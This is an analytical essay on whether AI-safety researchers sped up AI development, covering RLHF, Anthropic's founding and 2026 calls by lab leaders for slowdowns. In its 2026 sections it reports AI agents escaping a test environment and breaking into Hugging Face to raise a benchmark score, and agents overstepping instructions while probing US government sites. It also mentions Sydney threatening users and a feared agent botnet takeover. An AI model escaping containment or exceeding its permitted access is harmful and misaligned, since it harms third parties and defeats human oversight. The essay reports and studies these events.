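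Ngo's most damaging criticism is that people applied the argument to whichever input they wanted to work on and assumed that some other input would limit progress later. Some sped up algorithms, while others sped up investment or public awareness. If they all succeed, nothing may be left to slow the last stage. Several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. In that case, using up the spare hardware early would not slow the last stage much, and the early start would have brought it closer.

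Even some people who sympathise with the researchers no longer accept the overhang argument. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, defended much of their work in a reply to Ngo but said that, in retrospect, the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked. Another reader, who had once found them extremely convincing, now doubted that a four-year delay to the boom in language models would have made it much faster when it came.

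### What RLHF did for ChatGPT

OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3 in early 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

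The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For everyday requests, human feedback therefore improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Contractors who had not taken part in the training had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' tastes.

ChatGPT came out that November and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In January 2023 Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF. He argued that imitation works nearly as well, that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that basic methods have to exist before anyone can study how they fail. He also thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its chat format was convenient and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved.

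Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was "very confused" by this. In a comment on Christiano's post, he wrote that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

The comparison between the small InstructGPT and the large GPT-3 does not settle this. Ngo uses it against Christiano and describes that GPT-3 as fine-tuned by imitation, but it had received no such training. The comparison that matters is between RLHF and imitation in models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues report it too:

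| What the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT competed against | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained by imitation only | 73% |

On a chess-style rating scale, RLHF would account for a little under 60% of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, and imitation for the rest. This estimate is rough, because the same method would rank prompted GPT-3 above the imitation-trained model, the reverse of the paper's ranking. But the preference for InstructGPT over the imitation-trained model, at nearly three to one, is stronger than "nearly as well" suggests.

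Habryka also pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, which insulted and threatened users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought it commercially unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about what careful imitation could have achieved.

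Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the damage than their tone suggested. They agreed that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2–5%. Christiano thought its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Christiano expected that without ChatGPT, people would have noticed how good the models were when GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks later. If he was right, ChatGPT's release brought the boom forward by about fifteen weeks, and powerful AI by somewhat less.

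Habryka's statement that he gave this warning in advance matters more to the question of knowledge and incentives. He recalls arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembers Christiano answering that if this were true, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. That reasoning was economically sensible, but it turned out to be unreliable in a field where few people had tried. So the RLHF researchers heard the relevant strategic argument and rejected it.

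They were not obviously foolish to do so. Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, praised a follow-up paper on RLHF because its team had measured how the method breaks down under too much optimization pressure. When a reader pointed this out, Ngo became somewhat more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. Christiano thought the bigger case against safety researchers was their part in training language models in the first place.

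### When the replacements are colleagues

Researchers with doubts about scaling could tell themselves that another laboratory would do it anyway, but the people most likely to do so often came from their own small circle.

In 2019 Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, which was then more interested in agents that learn in virtual worlds. Hassabis doubted that language was worth much without experience of the physical world. Irving reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", for his new colleagues, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models.

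At OpenAI, John Schulman, who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several researchers motivated by alignment joined him because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A colleague remembers telling them that this was obviously not a good theory. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

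Anthropic was building the first version of Claude during the same period. People who wanted to make AI safer therefore played a large part in building early chatbots at all three companies. The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is much weaker when the likely replacements are former colleagues who share the same fears and could also be asked to hold back.

Still, the circle did not control the technology. Google had invented the transformer, the design all these models depend on, and Sutskever and Altman wanted to build larger models for their own reasons. Hao argues that the race to build huge models could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo disagrees, because chips were getting cheaper and others would eventually have tried. But even after GPT-3, Google's executives rejected a proposal from their head of research to pool computing power for one giant model, and they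 changed course only after ChatGPT. It seems plausible that the technology would have arrived a year or two later if everyone in the circle had refused to help.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

By the autumn of 2020, Amodei and his allies no longer trusted Altman. Hao reports that several of them told board members Altman had let them believe they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided both. They thought such behaviour could one day be catastrophic. Hao also writes that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed, which fits reports of struggles over power and credit.

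The founders knew from their own research that competing at the frontier would get more expensive every year. One of them told Hao that "if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock". This strategic knowledge made them hurry, because they wanted to enter and waiting would raise the cost.

They argued that a cautious company should work at the frontier because some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, and somebody careful should have access to them. By selling reliable products, such a company might also show its rivals that safety is good for business, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". They also thought governments were more likely to listen to a company that builds the technology than to outside critics. These arguments depend on the company staying near the frontier, because with mediocre models it would have little to study and less influence.

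The stated aim of Anthropic's first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment* (2021), was to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that such general assistants barely existed, so the researchers had to build one before they could align it. The paper argued that large language models now made it possible to tackle alignment directly, and that anyone who could do this "needs a good excuse for not doing so". That is a reasonable scientific position, but customers also pay for helpfulness, so every success at making the assistant more helpful brought Anthropic closer to having a product.

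### Claude and the promise about the frontier

Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but decided not to release it. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Amodei said the company had feared starting an arms race, as NDTV reported. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". As chief executive, Amodei has an interest in telling such a story, but Anthropic had given a similar account in March 2023, when it wrote that it had put safety research ahead of public release.

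This is one of the clearest cases in which strategic knowledge changed what a laboratory did. The founders worked out how a release would affect their rivals and gave up a commercial advantage as a result. But this gained little time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT within months and Anthropic followed in March 2023. Secrecy may not have helped much either. One participant in a later online discussion put about a 30% chance on OpenAI having developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about Claude. That is only a guess, but the plan did have a real weakness, since rivals can react to a model that the public has never seen.

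What Anthropic said about its future releases is harder to establish:

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| The writer Gwern Branwen, about a talk with Amodei in October 2022 | Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only the second-best |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | It generally did not publish capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" |
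| Anthropic's pitch to investors, spring 2023 | It planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months |
| Dustin Moskovitz | He believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier |
| Some Anthropic employees, later | This had been a general aim at the time, never a commitment |

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as a frontier model, and the dispute began over whether it had promised to stay behind its rivals. No known public document contains such a promise, but Moskovitz and Branwen independently came away with roughly that impression. Amodei may have described a plan that they heard as a promise, or he may have changed his mind as the market grew. He had seen how OpenAI's written commitments fared, and he did not give Anthropic even a written commitment on this point.

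### What Anthropic achieved and what it cost

The defence of Anthropic begins with its research. Ngo, one of its harsher critics, praises the early work of Chris Olah's team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In September 2023 Anthropic also promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability until it had matching safeguards, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example with their own frameworks. Christiano, who helped develop the idea, warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

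Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it pressed for amendments that critics thought would weaken SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It has since argued for stronger rules, including industry-wide limits on the pace of development. When a leading company asks for regulation, it is harder for others to claim that rules would be unworkable.

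Marks also makes a broader defence, arguing that today's models are capable of serious damage but mostly refrain from it. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. If alignment research helped to bring this about, critics cannot count only its commercial side effects. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. Nobody has measured how much of the good behaviour comes from work that only safety-minded people would have done, and customers would have demanded some of it anyway.

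Critics charge that Anthropic added a third serious competitor to the race, which in the race model makes disaster more likely. Anthropic did compete on capabilities. In July 2023 its model could take in about 75,000 words at a time, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 it was the first of the leading companies to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. Its founding also led people who might have worked only on safety to build frontier models. Marks, who works at Anthropic, advises people who want to improve the world that speeding up their favourite developer is very unlikely to be their best option.

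The early investment would have been hard to replace. Tallinn and other donors concerned about AI risk supplied much of it, and few other investors in 2021 would have backed an expensive laboratory with no product. Money was plentiful after ChatGPT, and Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023. Anthropic's founders therefore probably added a serious contender about two years before someone else would have. They may also have slowed OpenAI for a while by taking much of the GPT-3 team. The worst of the race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the scaling work that some of Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI helped make ChatGPT possible, so a fair account of their influence has to start in 2018, not 2021.

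### What more analysis could have told them

Another general paper on races would have told Anthropic's founders little, but research on narrower questions could have been more useful. In 2018 an economist could have asked whether buying more chips would lead manufacturers to make more, and the answer would have undermined the overhang argument before people built careers on it. Researchers could also have estimated how large a model the methods that would follow RLHF would need. Even a rough estimate might have shown that scaling up immediately would help products more than alignment.

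The most useful work would have been a list of the people able and willing to scale up language models in 2019. The list would have been short, and it would have included several people who feared the result and could then have discussed holding back together. An agreement among them would not have bound Sutskever or Google, but it would have tested the claim that somebody else was about to scale up the models.

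The founders learned something from OpenAI's history and set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. But when the trustees picked Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025, Anthropic recommended him for his experience of building a global company. The founders knew that investors can overwhelm a board, but this knowledge did not show them how to run an expensive company without relying on people who are good at making it grow.

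The founders also probably would not have accepted an analysis that told them to stay out. Ngo admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He recently found that he had once voted down an essay criticising the AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If a reader with no company to build reacted this way, the founders would have found unwelcome advice even easier to dismiss.

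People who did hold back gained little from it. Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thoughts. The group published none of these ideas and continued its theoretical work. For the next few years it had trouble raising money and keeping its staff.

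## Calls by laboratory leaders to slow down, 2023–2026

On 9 March 2023 Elon Musk registered xAI, a new competitor to the existing AI companies, in Nevada. The same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March, which urged every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The pause would hardly have slowed xAI, which had no model to stop training in March. Musk presented the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A six-month pause would have ended by then, and Grok was still weaker than GPT-4. The pause would have held OpenAI back while Musk hired staff and bought chips. But he had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had this reason to want a pause. In July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.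 He was repeating the replacement argument, and he was one of the few people rich enough to add another competitor.

None of the leading laboratories paused. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but governments and companies could also have used the time to work out how to slow down later, which does not require a capable model. They still had not done so when the leaders decided they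 wanted to slow down.

### What the leaders asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that this could lead to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and that people might then lose control. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause.

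On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI start-up Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. A week later 1,134 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI laboratories, including Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down in case this became necessary, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, and Altman said it had helped with the wording.

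The warnings became more urgent in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

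Amodei's first essay appeared that weekend. He wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

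On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Its researchers could presumably keep using the previous model, so the law would slow them down by less than the full wait. The government could also block a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability if safety had not kept up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

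Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The two founders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their plan mainly restricts how far AI gets ahead of people, whereas Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly it improves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day.

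### What the companies did in the same months

| 2026 | What people at the companies asked for | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic: a way to coordinate a pause | Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion |
| July | Employees: tools for slowing down | OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September | Pachocki and Amodei: slower progress | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's warning, and paused training again later in the month; Anthropic promised to admit evaluators |
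| November | Amodei: a law with a speed limit; Altman and Brockman: agreed limits | Anthropic's shares began trading, and it postponed work on its next model |

OpenAI's pauses both followed incidents. The second came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up a lead, because a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, even if it is not worried about a race between laboratories. GPT-6 Astra came out about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the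 break-in, although OpenAI may have finished training it before the July pause.

Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior capabilities leaders, were moving to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

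Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic was giving up half of it. But its smaller experiments continued, and he expected them to recover some of the lost time. The company also adopted only a 14-day version of the wait he wanted Congress to impose. It announced these measures less than two weeks after its shares started trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). New investors learned that the next product would be late, which suggests that Amodei was prepared to accept some loss.

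The day before the November appeals, by contrast, Google DeepMind credited its Gemini models' progress to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to limit by law.

### Why each company waits for the others

The July signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating.

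Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide to go slowly or fast. If there is no disaster, the winner of the race gets 100 and the loser 20. Companies that choose the same speed have equal chances of winning, and a company that goes fast alone wins nine times out of ten. The chance of disaster is 10% if both go slowly, 25% if one goes fast and 40% if both do. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both go slowly, for example, each expects 60 when there is no disaster, and 90% of 60 is 54. With A's result first, the expected results are:

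| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 54, 54 | 21, 69 |
| **A goes fast** | 69, 21 | 36, 36 |

Both companies prefer 54 to 36, so they have good reason to ask for a joint slowdown. But each company gains 15 by going fast, whatever the other does. Even if they promise each other to go slowly, each still does best by breaking the promise. A government could change this by imposing a penalty larger than 15 for going fast.

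In these illustrative numbers, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy. Leaders who say that AI could kill everyone presumably think it is much worse. In this example, going fast always adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If A's leaders count a disaster as a loss of more than 100, the extra risk outweighs the gain of 15, and they should slow down even if B doesn't.

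They can answer that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, because the other company would cause the disaster anyway. To represent this, let one fast company be just as dangerous as two, with a 40% chance of disaster, and count a disaster as a loss of 100:

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 44, 44 | −23, 15 |
| **A goes fast** | 15, −23 | −4, −4 |

Now each company does best by copying the other. If B goes slowly, A gets 44 by going slowly and 15 by going fast, so it has no reason to cheat. If B goes fast, A gets −4 by going fast and −23 by going slowly. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company needs to be sure that the other has slowed down, but no penalty is needed.

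The remedy therefore depends on what the leaders want and on how much one company's restraint reduces the risk. If they mostly care about winning, only enforcement will work. If they fear disaster but think one company's restraint is useless, reliable inspection may be enough. Amodei's plan includes both, since evaluators would inspect the companies and the government could block training. If one company's restraint does reduce the risk substantially, a sufficiently frightened leader has no excuse for waiting.

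Real companies can also slow down a little. As in the 2013 race model, a leader can give up some of its lead to be more cautious, and Anthropic's six weeks look like an example. Slowing down would be much harder for a company that was already behind.

The sums at stake make any of these choices harder. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market's value depended on expectations about AI by the summer of 2026, and a record one-third of American wealth was in the same shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was expected to tell investors it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. A chief executive who slows down alone has to explain to shareholders why the company should let a rival take that market.

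### Sincerity, self-interest and the case for leading

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, does not believe that the companies are trapped. In September he described alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*).

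This charge has some merit. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small laboratory roughly as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more. Large companies also have better access to the people who write the rules. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting that produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the details private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

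But the 60- to 90-day wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities than before, which only the leaders build. A start-up two years behind would lose no time and could use the delay to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, whereas a company looking for protection would usually ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits. So Sacks's explanation fits the audits fairly well but fits the wait badly.

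OpenAI's record fits almost no interpretation well. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. That would be surprising both from a company that sincerely wanted oversight and from one that wanted rules to burden its smaller rivals. The simplest explanation is that people at OpenAI have different aims. Its chief scientist can want a slowdown while its lobbyists do their job of keeping the company free to act.

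Amodei says that leading can be the safer course. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also defends the "race to the top" he had hoped to start with Anthropic, which he says works best from the lead. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the policy.

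Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that a company can get others to improve their safety from second place too, though less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the extra influence Anthropic gains by leading therefore does not justify inducing other companies to race towards superintelligence. Whether he is right depends on two quantities that nobody has measured: how much faster rivals develop AI because Anthropic is ahead, and how much more careful they are than they would be if it were slightly behind.

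Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. This is a serious promise, but he does not say what evidence would convince him. Anthropic's head of alignment science thinks there is a more than one-in-ten chance of human extinction within a decade, and that estimate has not led the company to stop.

The evidence from 2026 is more consistent with leaders who sincerely feared AI and believed in leading its development than with a plan to crush small competitors. Their belief in leading is not necessarily reliable, however, since it lets them keep both their companies and their hopes of saving the world. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slower one. A leader may sincerely want to slow down and still prefer a slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking.

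### What nobody yet knows how to do

By 2026, the laboratory leaders lacked practical knowledge of how to stop a race, though they needed no more papers on why races are dangerous.

Laboratory leaders do not know how to verify a slowdown. In June the Anthropic researchers said they would work with others to develop the systems a credible pause would need, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which implies that such systems did not exist. Outsiders can count a company's public releases, but the most important work happens internally. In September, for example, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. If an agreement covered only large training runs, a company could continue small experiments and catch up later, as Anthropic expected to do in part during its own delay.

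Evaluators inside the companies could see much of this. But their reports have to convince rivals, and the most convincing evidence may be the most useful to those rivals. For example, a detailed account of how a company's models speed up its research could show competitors how to do the same. Someone would have to design a way for inspectors to prove a slowdown without revealing the company's methods, and companies would have to trust the inspectors.

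It is also unclear what an agreement should measure. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but a model may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a project, so someone has to decide which abilities count. Amodei's wait would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and someone would have to define "significantly". If an agreement relied on a single test, companies could hold down their models' scores on it while improving the abilities it did not cover.

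The length of Amodei's wait is also a guess. Nobody has shown that evaluators can find a new model's important faults in 60 days, or that they need 90. Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment, and other laboratories could learn from it if the company publishes what its staff found in that time.

Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law, since competition law generally forbids rivals from coordinating in ways that restrict what they offer customers. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. That support was lacking in September, when Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country could not pause because China wouldn't. In the same month Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to share information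 about AI dangers, but it is still unknown whether either government could check the other's data centres well enough to trust a slowdown.

### What 2026 can say about 2015

Several of the same people were involved in 2015 and 2026. Altman had warned publicly about AI before he founded OpenAI in 2015, and in 2026 he was again warning about it while building it. This counts against the idea that another clear warning would have changed his plans in 2015.

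The Hugging Face break-in seems to have affected him more than years of argument. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development. No researcher could have given him that experience in 2015, when no AI agents were capable of escaping. If leaders respond mainly to accidents at their own companies, then written warnings have less influence than their quality deserves, and having a plan ready for an accident may matter more.

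But the pressure on laboratory leaders in 2026 is weak evidence of how strong the incentives were in 2015. A chief executive who slows down today has shareholders, thousands of employees and rivals a few months behind. Altman and Musk had none of these when they exchanged their first emails about OpenAI. If they had stayed out, they would have lost an ambition and some influence over Google, but no existing business. The fact that nobody can talk the head of a trillion-dollar company into stopping alone doesn't show that nobody could have talked Altman and Musk out of starting OpenAI.

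An earlier agreement would also have needed fewer participants. In 2015 DeepMind was the only well-funded laboratory with AGI as its declared goal. By 2026 an agreement had to cover at least four large American companies, several smaller ones and their Chinese competitors. If each participant independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, two will both keep it 81% of the time, but seven will all keep it only 48% of the time.

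The people who run the companies in 2026 are also a selected group, because anyone who heard the arguments about races in 2015 and decided not to start a laboratory is not running one now. Altman, Amodei and Musk heard the warnings and went ahead, so their conduct cannot show how many others the warnings deterred.

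## Whether more strategic research would have helped

People who took part in these events disagree about what went wrong, and the value of more strategic research depends on which explanation is right. If the early safety field was merely bad at strategy, better analysis would have helped a lot. It would have helped much less if the people in charge wanted power and would have found reasons to take it anyway, or if no better option existed.

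### Power and inevitability

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that many people in the field wanted to pull some lever that felt important, and favoured whichever arguments justified pulling it. The biggest levers usually came with money, prestige and access to powerful people. Ngo also blames a habit of treating outcomes as inevitable. He calls one such pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", as quoted in *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to the first post in his series.

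If the lure of power caused the backfires, people with little to gain should have held back more often. Ngo points out that outsiders with few resources did. MIRI kept its research private by default. A researcher known as Janus knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning, but did not publicise this widely. The method became popular more than a year later. But Amodei's team also delayed its scaling laws paper, and Anthropic held back Claude, so people with far more at stake can hold back too.

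It is also easy to accuse people of seeking power, because almost any attempt to change the world gives some influence to the person who makes it. The accusation fits OpenAI's founders, who put most of their effort into the one option that would give them control. It partly fits Open Philanthropy's wish for a board seat, but it hardly fits Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Thiel, which gained him very little.

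Whether a risky step was inevitable is easier to examine, and depends partly on whether groups decide independently. Suppose four groups could take the step, one refuses, and the other three each have an independent 50% chance of taking it. The step still happens 87.5% of the time, so refusing would make little difference. But the people who built the early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic shared many of the same fears, so whatever persuaded one group to refuse might well have persuaded the others.

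Ngo therefore advises people to decide as if they were choosing for a much wider group. But their answer will depend on which group they imagine. One reader objected that if everyone who fears AI had refused to build it, Google, Facebook and the universities would have carried on without them.

### Bad strategy

Wei Dai thinks Ngo overlooks a simpler cause, which is that people, including those in the early safety field, are very bad at strategy and philosophy. His main example is MIRI's plan to build a safe superintelligence with a small team. In one popular alternative history, Open Philanthropy backs MIRI instead of OpenAI. Dai believes that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for another attempt at the same plan, though people dispute whether MIRI still had that plan by then.

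Ngo replied that this comes close to a general sceptical argument that could count against anyone. Dai said he uses his scepticism only to decide where to look, and then tries to find specific errors. His scepticism led him to criticise MIRI when most of its community supported it, and later to decide against investing in Anthropic.

If incompetence were the only cause, we would expect mistakes in every direction, including worried people turning down good grants or staying out of useful projects. The known mistakes are mostly in founding, funding and building, which suggests bias. But the record is lopsided too, because mistaken decisions not to start a laboratory rarely get recorded. Dai's explanation also works well for mistakes that benefited nobody much, such as his own advice in 2004 to put more resources into publicity.

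### Whether there was anything better to do

Perhaps nobody could have done much better. One participant in the debate over Ngo's first post suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. Telling people that AGI mattered was also bound to make some of them race. Nielsen (2025) makes the related point in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

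RLHF fits this account, although Oliver Habryka recalls warning in advance that it would make language models easier to sell. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's second post argued that companies would have solved the problems that put customers off even without safety researchers' help, and that the researchers could have spent those years on problems with no commercial value. If that is right, knowing how easily alignment work turns into capabilities would have been useful strategic knowledge.

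The difficulty of alignment also explains research outcomes better than organisations' decisions. It did not force OpenAI to give Microsoft a veto over mergers, or Open Philanthropy to announce a $30 million grant without asking for a say in OpenAI's structure.

Critics and defenders often disagree because they use different baselines. Ngo accuses the field of "pessimization", his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. One reader compared the real world with one that had no safety field, and thought the field had probably put alignment further ahead at any given level of capability. Another compared it with a world in which the same people refused to work on capabilities, and thought that world would now have many more independent safety groups. Both could be right, but the second comparison is the relevant one for research, because research helps people choose among the options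 they have.

### What 17 experts counted as mistakes

Many of these explanations were already circulating before Ngo's posts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what big mistakes the safety community had made.

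| Criticism | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract argument and too little testing | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too much deference to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Too close to the leading companies | 3 |
| Too little attention to the public and to policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |

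These figures are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Five experts said that the three companies' existence was probably bad, but the other twelve did not necessarily disagree. The interviewer chose people for their seniority, variety of views and ease of contact. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. The interviews therefore show the range of opinion better than how common each opinion was.

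Ryan Greenblatt's answer was close to Dai's. He called the field a random group of people and saw no reason to expect good decisions from it. Ngo already thought the field was too inclined to seek money, influence and control. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, saw motivated reasoning that didn't involve money. She thought people wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. By contrast, Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had gotten policymakers' attention.

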